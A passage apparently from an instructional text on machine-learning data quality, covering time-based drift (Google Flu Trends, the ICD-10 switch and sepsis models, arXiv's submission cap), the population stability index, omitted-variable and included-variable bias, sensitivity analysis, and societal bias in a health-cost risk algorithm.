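concept drift: P₀(*Y* | *X*) ≠ P₁(*Y* | *X*), but P₀(*X*) = P₁(*X*)

Covariate shift, described earlier for models that move between hospitals, can also happen over time at one hospital, for example if the patients get older while the risk at any given age stays the same. In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but the cases with it look the same as before. Flu, for instance, is more common in winter but causes the same symptoms. In concept drift, the chance of the outcome changes for cases with the same features, for example because a new treatment has made a disease less deadly. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) defines concept drift to include cases where the features also change, which is probably more realistic.

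Label shift usually changes P(*Y* | *X*) too, which is easy to miss. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever, and so do 10% of people without flu. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, the chance that a patient with a fever has it is

(0.05 × 0.80)/(0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

If 20% of the patients have flu, the same calculation gives 67%. A model that learned the first figure in October would be badly wrong in January, although flu itself hadn't changed.

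System drift can cause any of these. Once the job site's log counts clicks only after five seconds, the same user looking at the same listing is less likely to produce a recorded click. This is concept drift by the definition above, even though users' taste in jobs hasn't changed. A developer can use the machine-learning terms to work out what a model will get wrong, but needs something like Salganik's list to find the cause.

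### Changes during the training period and after it

Suppose the job site changed its log at the start of April, and recorded clicks fell from 10% of the listings it displayed to 6%. If it displays the same number of listings every month, the average for the whole year is

(3 × 10% + 9 × 6%)/12 = 7%

which is wrong for both periods. A model trained on that year may also find a false explanation for the drop. If hotels mostly advertise from April onwards, hotel jobs will look unpopular. A random held-out test would miss this too. For changes like this, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, recommend splitting the data at the date of the change, or giving priority to the later part, and documenting the date as a boundary between two versions of the dataset.

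If the log changes after the developer has trained the model, the training data are consistent but the model is out of date. It will predict clicks on 10% of listings when the log will record clicks on 6%. This is easy to spot by regularly comparing predictions with outcomes, but often nobody does. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

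### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC publishes that figure from its own surveillance, but usually about two weeks late, so an instant estimate would have been useful. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from past CDC reports.

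In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

Changes to Google's search engine are a plausible cause of Flu Trends' errors. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 it announced that it was listing possible diagnoses for searches about symptoms such as a cough. Someone with a cold might then click through to a search about flu, which Flu Trends could count as a sign of flu. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold also rose and fell closely with the errors.

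But this evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms that the service used, so outsiders couldn't check whether the affected searches were among them. Google also reported 86 changes on its search blog in June and July 2012 alone, so it isn't hard to find some that fit.

The service had other problems. With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match the flu data by chance. For example, the engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The original version also completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season and two years before Google announced the suggested searches. News coverage of a bad flu season may have added to the errors in early 2013, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

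Google's engineers also left recent CDC reports out of the model. A simple forecast based on past CDC reports and the time of year had about a third less error than Flu Trends. Adding that information to Flu Trends cut its error roughly in half, so the searches contained some useful information. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the following flu season, says the errors were likely due "at least in part" to the search changes and to the decision not to use past CDC reports. Nobody outside Google could work out how much each contributed.

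### The change of diagnosis codes in October 2015

Hospital records are a clearer example because we know when and how the system changed. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), so the same illness got a different code from one day to the next.

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) studied how such changes affect models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study used the records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Each model used 24 hours of a patient's data to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours later.

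The researchers couldn't get the commercial models that hospitals use, so they built their own with similar features. One feature set, based on a Dascena product, had six vital signs and the patient's age. The other, based on an Epic product, had more than 40 features, including lab results, medication and diagnosis codes. They trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and from three later periods. The scores below are AUCs, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

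| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic features | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic features | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, Dascena features | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

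By 2017–2019, the neural network that used diagnosis codes was barely better than guessing. Its training data contained only the old codes, so it couldn't use the new ones. When Yang and colleagues removed the nine features that relied on codes and retrained the network, its score for those years rose by about 0.15.

The codes don't explain the whole loss, because logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, lost about 0.08 with or without them. One likely reason is a change in the label. The study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered both antibiotics and a microbiology sample. In later years, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Patients may have been falling ill just as early as before, but been labeled later because their samples were taken later.

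A developer who mixed all the years together would have seen none of this. When Yang and colleagues assigned patients to training and testing regardless of year, the neural network with codes scored 0.787, the best result of any model. Without the codes it scored 0.783. The codes therefore added almost nothing in the usual kind of test, and did a lot of damage when the model had to work on later patients. (A real hospital might have retrained its model after the switch, which the experiment didn't allow for.)

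*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes models for heart failure and stroke, trained on data up to 2013, whose performance declined gradually and then dropped rapidly between October and December 2015.

One remedy is to translate the old and new codes into a shared set of broader diagnoses. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* when they built models to predict suicide attempts from Massachusetts health records. Their older models still did worse. On patients from 2020, a model trained on data up to 2015 had an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.888 for one trained on all the data up to 2019. The code switch may have contributed, but the older model also had four fewer years of data, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic.

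Xiong and colleagues propose a method that fits a separate model to each year's data, treats mixtures of those models as possible futures, and picks the model that performs best in the worst of those futures. After two years, the method's models had lost 2.6% of their advantage over guessing, while models trained on all past data at once had lost 5.1%. The method assumes that future data will resemble some mixture of past data, which may not hold when a new coding system is introduced.

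Removing the features that changed doesn't always help. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that estimates a US veteran's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died in that time fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which amounted to 18,288 more false alarms. When the researchers retrained the model without the features that had shifted, the decline was no smaller.

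A fall in the outcome rate explains most of this. The share of all veterans who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, probably because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. If the score flags the same number of people and catches the same fraction of bad outcomes, that fall alone would lower the 18.3% to about 14.4%. There was no faulty feature to remove. The AUC stayed stable, so anyone who monitored only that would have missed the extra false alarms.

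### What a count of arXiv papers measures

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before other scientists have reviewed them. Its monthly count of submissions looks like a convenient measure of how much research people are doing. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own statement on the subject, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools, which make some of the work faster.

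On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

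The meaning of the count was already changing before October. Boboris writes that the number of papers used to be a rough proxy for the amount of research because there was a practical limit on how fast people could produce them. As people began using AI, the count came to include papers that had taken much less work, which is behavioural drift. The cap added system drift, because since October the total has also depended on how many people are willing to act as submitters and on what researchers do with a third paper, which they might hold back until the next month, merge with another or post elsewhere.

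The 4% rise from September to October therefore doesn't show that the cap had no effect, because nobody knows what the total would have been without it. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy and physics blog telescoper (2026) points out. If many did, the total would hardly change, but the number of papers per submitter would fall. An analyst who ranked submitters by activity would find nobody with more than two papers in October and might conclude that the most prolific researchers had slowed down.

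Other rules changed during the two years in which submissions doubled. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only with proof of peer review (Singh, 2025). That probably held submissions down, so it can't explain the doubling, but it affects any comparison between computer science and other subjects.

### How to look for a change in the recording system

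The first step is to build a timeline of software releases, changes to forms, new codes and new rules, using sources such as release notes, old versions of forms and long-serving staff. Small technical changes belong on it too, because new record software can store the same information in a different format, which is enough to cause errors in a model's output (Hatherley, 2025, *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*). It is best to finish the timeline before looking at any charts because, as with Google's 86 changes, someone who starts from a jump in the data can usually find an event to blame.

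The developer then plots the features, missing values and labels over time, as in the general exploration, and marks the events from the timeline on the charts. Weekly or daily figures are better than yearly ones, which can make a sudden change look gradual. There is some evidence that this is worth doing before training. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* reports a strong link in the Boston hospital's database between shifts visible in the data beforehand and later changes in model performance. The classifier test described earlier can supplement the charts.

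When many variables jump on the same day, the recording system may have changed, because a population rarely changes overnight but a software release can affect every column. Fernández-Narro and colleagues analysed the notes from 2,574,230 emergency medical calls in the Valencia region of Spain. They found an abrupt change at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and its data storage system. Models trained only on the earliest calls performed worst on the rest. The notes changed again in March 2020, but the researchers haven't found the reason. The pandemic is an obvious candidate, and it could have changed the calls, the way staff wrote about them, or both.

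To distinguish a real change from a change in recording, the developer needs a source that recorded data the same way throughout. Suppose the share of a hospital's patients with a recorded diabetes diagnosis drops from 20% to 16% in the month when the codes change. If the pharmacy's records show as many patients on insulin as before, the number of people with diabetes probably hasn't fallen. Insurance claims would not help, because they contain the same codes.

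The most direct check is to record a sample of cases under both systems. The hospital could have its coders recode 500 patients from before the switch under the new rules. Suppose 100 have diabetes under the old rules and 85 under the new ones, with 80 in both groups. The new rules alone would lower the recorded rate from 20% to 17%, which accounts for about three points of the four-point drop. The margin of error is about 2 points either way, so a larger sample would be better. The developer would also learn which kinds of patients gain or lose the diagnosis, and might be able to convert old records to the new rules.

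Recoding takes many hours of skilled work, though software can greatly reduce them. The job site, for example, could log clicks under both definitions for two weeks before dropping the old one. Recoding doesn't work for changes like arXiv's cap, because nobody can recode a paper that was never submitted.

### The population stability index and its false alarms

With hundreds of features, nobody can study every chart closely, so developers often calculate a number for each feature and look at the largest. A common choice, especially in banking, is the *population stability index* (PSI). The developer divides a feature into groups, finds each group's share of the cases in the old and new periods, and calculates

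PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share)

Suppose three income groups had shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 last year and have shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 this year. Then

PSI = (−0.1) × ln(0.8) + 0 × ln(1) + 0.1 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.063

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change and anything higher as large change. A PSI of 0.063 therefore counts as little change, even though the third group has grown by half. If that group were patients with no recorded blood pressure instead of people with a certain income, a developer would want to know why it had grown.

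The thresholds also ignore the number of cases. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about

(number of groups − 1) × (1/old cases + 1/new cases)

With three groups and 1,000 cases in each period, that is 0.004, so 0.063 would be clear evidence of a change. With only 50 cases in each period, it is 0.08, so 0.063 would not be evidence of a change.

Significance tests have the opposite weakness, since they flag trivial differences in very large files. With a million records a month, a test would flag a change in a group's share from 50% to 50.2%, for which the PSI is only about 0.00002. It therefore makes sense to check both the size of a change and whether chance could explain it.

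Seasons also cause false alarms. In the Valencia data, Fernández-Narro and colleagues saw a difference between warm and cold months in the wording of the notes alone. A developer who compared January with July would find drift every year. Comparing January with the previous January avoids this if the data go back far enough and the previous January was normal.

A model can stop working even when the distribution of its features is stable. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 65, and 20% of them return within 30 days, compared with 10% of younger patients. Later, a new home-visit programme reduces the rate for older patients to 10%, while a shortage of clinic appointments raises the rate for younger ones to 20%. The age groups are still the same size, so the PSI is zero. The overall readmission rate is still 15%, so a chart of the label by date is also flat. But a model trained on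 the old records would still rate older patients as the higher risk, although younger patients are now twice as likely to return.

Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume that the relation between features and outcome has stayed the same, and that developers usually can't verify this without a separate test. In this example, that test is to plot the readmission rate for each age group by month, which requires recent labels. A hospital has those labels after 30 days, but a lender may wait years to see who repays and in the meantime can only watch early signs such as missed payments.

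## Omitted variables: when something that matters was not recorded

A home-visit programme can lower older patients' readmission rate without being recorded in the hospital's file. An analyst who has only that file will attribute the programme's effect to something that was recorded. This is omitted-variable bias, and it can occur even if nothing changes over time.

Omitting a variable biases the estimated effect of a recorded feature only if the variable affects the outcome and is related to that feature. For instance, bad weather makes patients miss clinic appointments. If patients of every age face the same weather, leaving weather out makes individual predictions less certain but doesn't distort the estimated effect of age.

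### The bias formula

Suppose a factory wants to know how much training raises its workers' output. Let *y* be the number of items a worker makes per day, *x* the hours of training and *z* the years of experience. The true relation, leaving out random noise, is

*y* = 2*x* + 3*z*

In this factory, a worker with one more hour of training has, on average, half a year more experience:

*z* = 0.5*x* + *v*

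where *v* is the part of experience that is unrelated to training. Nobody recorded experience, so the analyst can only compare output with training. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*y* = 2*x* + 3(0.5*x* + *v*) = 3.5*x* + 3*v*

Because *v* is unrelated to *x*, it behaves like noise. The analyst gets a slope of 3.5 instead of 2. In general,

estimated effect = true effect + (omitted variable's effect × its slope on the included variable)

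If either condition fails, the term in brackets is zero. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, derives the version of the formula for a regression with several recorded features. This version first removes whatever those features explain.

The bias can also reverse the estimate's sign. If the factory trained mainly its newest workers, so that each extra hour of training went with one year less experience, the estimate would be 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1, and training would appear to reduce output.

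### Good forecasts and bad decisions

The figure of 3.5 overstates the effect of training, but it is the right one for forecasting. If one worker has had ten more hours of training than another, the best guess is that she makes 35 more items a day, because she probably also has five more years of experience. A forecast based on the true effect would be 20, which is too low. But if a manager sends somebody on a ten-hour course, output rises by only 20, because the course adds no experience. A missing variable may therefore do little harm to a forecast, as long as conditions stay the same and nobody uses the model to decide who gets trained.

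*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

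The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. The models' features covered medical history, physical examination, lab tests and chest X-rays, but not the care patients later received. Intensive care lowers the risk of death and was more common among patients with asthma, so the bias was negative and large enough to hide the danger of asthma.

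Suppose, for example, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will do well on a held-out test, because the held-out patients got intensive care too. But if a hospital used the model to send 1,000 such patients home, about 200 would die instead of 50.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still considered them too risky to use on patients. It could have corrected the asthma problem, but it could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. It chose logistic regression, which had the same problem, because anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

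Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model on 9,847 of these patients, tested it on another 4,352, and plotted the effect of each feature. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably don't order the test for people who look healthy, so the doctor's impression of the patient is another omitted variable.

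A developer can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term sets the effect to zero, which is still too low, and the correct effect can't be estimated from the data. Even a record of each patient's treatment would help only if some patients with asthma had received ordinary care. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

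Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original version a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients with asthma fare under the care they normally get, and with that care they do fare better than average.

### A competitor that did not exist yet

Lists of bias in machine learning often illustrate omitted variables with a different sort of example. In Mehrabi and colleagues' version, a company builds a fairly accurate model of how many customers will cancel their subscriptions each year. Soon afterwards, a new competitor offers the same service at half the price, and most customers cancel, which the model did not predict. Mehrabi and colleagues call the competitor an omitted variable.

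By the formula, the competitor's presence probably wasn't a source of omitted-variable bias when the company trained the model. If the competitor didn't exist during the training period, its presence was zero for every customer, and something that never varies can't be related to any feature or bias the estimates. The model described that period correctly, and then the market changed. This is concept drift rather than system drift, because customers' behaviour changed while the company's recording system stayed the same.

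The competitor would have been an omitted variable if it had already been operating in some cities. Suppose 20% of customers cancelled in those cities and 10% elsewhere, regardless of age. If 80% of customers under 30 lived in the competitor's cities, compared with 40% of older customers, the cancellation rates would be

under 30: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

older: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%

A model that leaves out the competitor would attribute the four-point gap to age. The company might then offer discounts to young people everywhere, including in cities where the competitor wasn't drawing them away.

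After drift, a developer can retrain the model on recent data, but retraining doesn't remove an omitted variable and can create one. If the company retrains on two years of records and the competitor was present only in the second year, the cancellations may appear to result from something else that changed at about the same time, such as the design of the company's app.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

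In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of the women who applied to its graduate programmes than of the men. The figures below, for the six largest departments, are a standard teaching example and come with the statistics program R.

| Department | Men who applied | Share admitted | Women who applied | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
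| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Overall, the admission rate for women was 14 percentage points lower than for men. Within departments, women had a higher rate than men in four of the six and a slightly lower rate in the other two. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and about half of the men applied to them, compared with only 7% of the women. Department therefore met both conditions for omitted-variable bias, since it affected the chance of admission and was related to gender.

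One way to account for department is to keep each department's admission rates for men and women, but calculate what the overall admission rates would be if both groups had applied to the departments in the same proportions as all applicants. The overall rates become 43% for women and 39% for men, so the gap reverses. Nearly all of the four-point difference comes from department A.

Mehrabi and colleagues list the Berkeley case under Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern changes or reverses when an analyst splits the data into groups. The paradox was easy to resolve because Berkeley had recorded each applicant's department. If it had recorded only gender and the admission decision, nobody could have discovered the reversal.

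The table is evidence against the idea that admissions committees generally turned women down more often than men applying to the same department. But it doesn't show whether the university treated women fairly. If teachers had steered women away from department A, or if the university had given fewer places to the subjects women preferred, comparing applicants within departments would hide the effect.

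### Adding variables that hide discrimination

Adding every available variable can therefore be a mistake too. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung et al., 2018) calls this *included-variable bias*. One of its examples is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for certain jobs without showing that the work needed one. The rule excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones.

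Suppose an employer hires every applicant with a diploma and nobody without one. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, all from people who could do the job. In group A, 600 applicants have diplomas, compared with 300 in group B, so the hiring rates are 60% and 30%. If an analyst adjusts for diplomas, the gap disappears, because applicants with the same diploma status have the same hiring rate in both groups. The adjustment has removed the effect of the rule that caused the gap.

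Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk, or pat down, someone they suspect of carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of Black people and 58% of Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. Adjusting for everything officers had recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2.

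Jung and colleagues wanted to know whether officers frisked people of different races at different rates when the risk was the same. Neither number measures this. The 1.7 doesn't account for risk, and the 1.2 is adjusted for details such as "furtive movements" whether or not they have much to do with carrying a weapon. The researchers instead used all the recorded details to estimate each person's chance of having a weapon, then compared people with similar chances. In this method, a detail counts only to the extent that it helps predict a weapon.

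To test the method, Jung and colleagues simulated stops in which race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk. At equal risk, the true odds ratios of being frisked were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people, because the simulated officers relied on details that were poor guides to risk. The regression with every variable showed roughly equal frisk rates, while the new method came very close to the true ratios. For the real stops, they concluded that traditional tests can substantially underestimate the disparity.

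The researchers' risk estimates also have an omitted-variable problem. The labels are selective because they come only from people whom officers frisked. An officer may also have reacted to a suspicious answer that nobody recorded. The researchers therefore recalculated the disparity under various assumptions about how common and how important such an unrecorded factor might be.

Developers sometimes leave a variable out on purpose. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) mentions the worry that it could be a proxy for a protected group. Before adding or dropping a variable, it helps to write down which comparison the variable is supposed to make fair. In the New York case, that comparison is between people equally likely to be carrying a weapon.

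### Finding out what the file lacks

The easiest check is to ask the people who made the decisions what they knew that wasn't recorded. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk, Caruana recalls taking the asthma rule to the project's doctors. They explained the role of intensive care and added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. That conversation produced two candidates for the missing variable. But people don't always know what influenced them, and they may not admit it if they do.

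Another approach is to look for pairs of cases that match on every recorded feature but had very different outcomes, and find out how they differed. The factory might find two workers with 20 hours of training each, one of whom makes 15 more items a day. Their supervisor would probably say the faster one has more experience. Some of these differences are luck. If every borrower of a certain type has a 10% chance of default, 18% of pairs will have different outcomes (2 × 0.10 × 0.90) even if no important variable is missing.

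Splitting the results by site, time and source can show that an effect depends on something local. If asthma appeared protective only at hospitals that sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, treatment would be the likely explanation. Mehrabi and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit in which the average comment became shorter over the years, even though comments became longer within each group of users who joined in the same year. The overall average fell because newer users wrote shorter comments and made up a growing share of the total. A result that holds across every split is only weak evidence against an omitted variable, because every hospital may follow the same practice.

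A developer can also test a relation that should be zero, as with the film advertisements and searches for car rental. A course can't affect what workers produced the year before they took it. But if the developer compares the previous year's output with later training, the slope will be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, because the workers who later got more training were already more experienced. Any clear departure from zero would be a warning. If experience mattered as much that year as it does now, subtracting this slope from the original 3.5 also gives the corrected estimate of 2. A slope of zero would be less conclusive, because the missing variable might be new, such as better machines for the workers who took the course.

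Linking a sample of cases to richer records takes more work but can measure the missing variable directly. The factory could look up 200 workers in its personnel files and estimate both the effect of experience and the slope of experience on training. It could then use the formula to correct the estimate for the whole workforce. For pneumonia patients, the richer records would be treatment charts. The sample has to be representative, and it won't be if, for example, the factory has thrown away the files of everyone who left.

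### How strong would a missing variable have to be?

Sometimes no richer records exist. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that the data alone can't refute even the assumption that there is no omitted-variable bias. The test of the previous year's output works only because we know from outside the data that a course can't affect output from the year before it. Analysts can still use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong a missing variable would have to be to change the conclusion.

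Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, proposed a measure that anyone can calculate from an ordinary regression table. It needs the *t*-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom (*df*), which is the number of records minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. The *robustness value* is

RV = ½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²), where *f* = |*t*|/√*df*

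Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations, use a survey of refugees from Darfur, in Sudan. The question was whether people who had been injured in attacks on their villages in 2003 and 2004 were more or less willing to make peace. Among 1,276 refugees, those with injuries scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, after adjustment for village, gender and several other features. The *t*-value was 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so

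*f* = 4.18/√783 ≈ 0.149

RV ≈ ½ × (√(0.0005 + 0.0893) − 0.0223) ≈ 0.139

or about 14%. This means that a missing variable could reduce the estimate to zero if it explained 14% of the variation in who was injured and 14% of the variation in attitudes to peace, counting only variation that the recorded features leave unexplained. A variable that explained less than 14% of both could not. To make the result statistically insignificant, 7.6% of each would be enough.

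A variable can also be strong on one side and weak on the other. The size of the bias is

bias = standard error × √*df* × √(*R*²Y × *R*²D/(1 − *R*²D))

where *R*²Y is the share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that the missing variable accounts for, and *R*²D is the same for the feature of interest, here injury. Even a variable that accounted for all the remaining variation in attitudes would have to explain 2.2% of the variation in injury to bring the estimate to zero.

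To judge whether 14% is a lot, Cinelli and colleagues use gender as a benchmark, because the attackers targeted women but otherwise seem to have had little reason to choose one villager over another. A missing variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12.5% of the variation in attitudes and 0.9% of the variation in injury. It would reduce the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075, and a variable three times as strong would reduce it to 0.03.

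The choice of comparison matters a lot. A missing variable only a fifth as strong as village would reverse the result, giving an estimate of −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues think such a variable is unlikely, because village was by far the most important influence on both injury and attitudes. Someone might disagree if they think the attackers aimed at the centre of each village, where people may have held different political views. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, notes that these methods usually require the analyst to judge directly how large a bias is plausible.

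A robustness value of 14% is not a 14% chance of error. No threshold separates safe results from unsafe ones, and Cinelli and colleagues warn against treating the value as a test to pass. A critic who wants to dismiss the Darfur result should be able to name a plausible variable strong enough to overturn it, and a defender should be able to explain why such a variable is unlikely to exist.

### Recent work on hidden confounding

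A *confounder* is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its outcome. For example, experience might influence both training and output. When nobody has recorded the confounder, researchers call this *hidden confounding*. Much recent work adapts sensitivity analysis to data and models that the original method doesn't suit.

Strezhnev deals with causes that are the same for everyone in a group. In one study, researchers estimated how a county's exposure to rising seas affects its residents' support for climate policies. The usual calculation gave a robustness value of 7.4%. But a missing county-level variable can't explain why two people in the same county disagree, and only about a third of the unexplained variation in support was between counties. Strezhnev's correction for this raises the value to 12.7%, so the result is more robust to omitted variables than it had seemed.

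Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues extended the approach to flexible machine-learning models in *Long Story Short* (2021). In an example about how strongly demand responds to price, the robustness values were only about 1% to 2%. The researchers thought differences in people's true income that the data didn't capture could plausibly overturn the findings. A more flexible model can fit complicated relations between recorded features, but it still has no information about unrecorded ones.

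Recommendation systems have a similar problem. A user's salary may affect both which products they click on and how they rate them, but a shop rarely knows it. Li (2026) explains in *PUID* that reweighting by recorded features leaves the ratings biased, even if the developer estimates the weights perfectly. If showing items at random would cost too much, the developer can assume a limit on how much the hidden variable could change each weight, and train the model to perform well in the worst case within that limit.

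Earlier versions of the worst-case method set the same limit for everyone. Li sets a separate limit for each pair of user and item, arguing that the shop knows much more about some users than others, and reports better results than existing methods on three real datasets. To set the limits, Li assumes that hidden confounding is weak wherever the recorded features predict well which items a user interacts with. That could be wrong, because the features might predict 95% of a user's interactions correctly while the other 5%, such as a few expensive purchases, depend almost entirely on salary.

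## Societal bias: when records carry prejudice and unequal treatment

Societal bias is easier to overlook than a gap in the data, such as a shop never asking about salary, because the relevant column exists and may be completely full. But its values partly depend on how people treated the person they describe. This can happen in three ways.

A record can accurately describe an unequal world. Martel and Villeneuve report in *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources* that women make up 3% of the entries in the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress. For most of its history Congress had few women or none, so correcting mistakes in the directory would hardly change that figure. Baumann describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their employment potential. Women, older people and disabled people got systematically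 lower scores, which reduced their access to support. The scores may well have been accurate, because disabled people do take longer to find work if employers avoid hiring them.

A prejudiced evaluator can also assign the wrong label, as the managers in the earlier example did when they marked 100 qualified applicants in group B as unqualified.

Finally, a proxy can measure groups differently even if everyone who records it is careful and fair. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) mention prescriptions for pain medication as a proxy for pain. If doctors prescribe less to one group for the same pain, even a perfectly accurate list of prescriptions will understate that group's pain.

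| Form | What goes wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate record of an unequal world | Nothing in the recording | Decide whether the model should repeat the pattern |
| Label from a prejudiced judge | Equally good cases get different labels | Have other people judge a sample again without knowing the group |
| Proxy that measures groups differently | Equal needs or abilities produce different recorded values | Compare the proxy with a more direct measure, group by group |

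A check that detects one form of societal bias can miss another. Blind re-judging can't reveal that medical bills understate one group's illness, because an accountant who adds up a patient's bills again without knowing the patient's race will get the same total. Neither blind re-judging nor a more direct measure would reveal an error in the list of members of Congress.

### Health-care cost as a stand-in for health need

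The best-documented case of an uneven proxy comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. The software used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's costs, and race was not among its features. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the software prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

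Outside researchers can rarely see how such software works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, label and scores, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They found the error by making three comparisons.

The researchers first compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. These showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

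Next, they compared costs for Black and White patients with the same score and found little difference. In the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The software therefore predicted cost, its label, about equally well for both groups.

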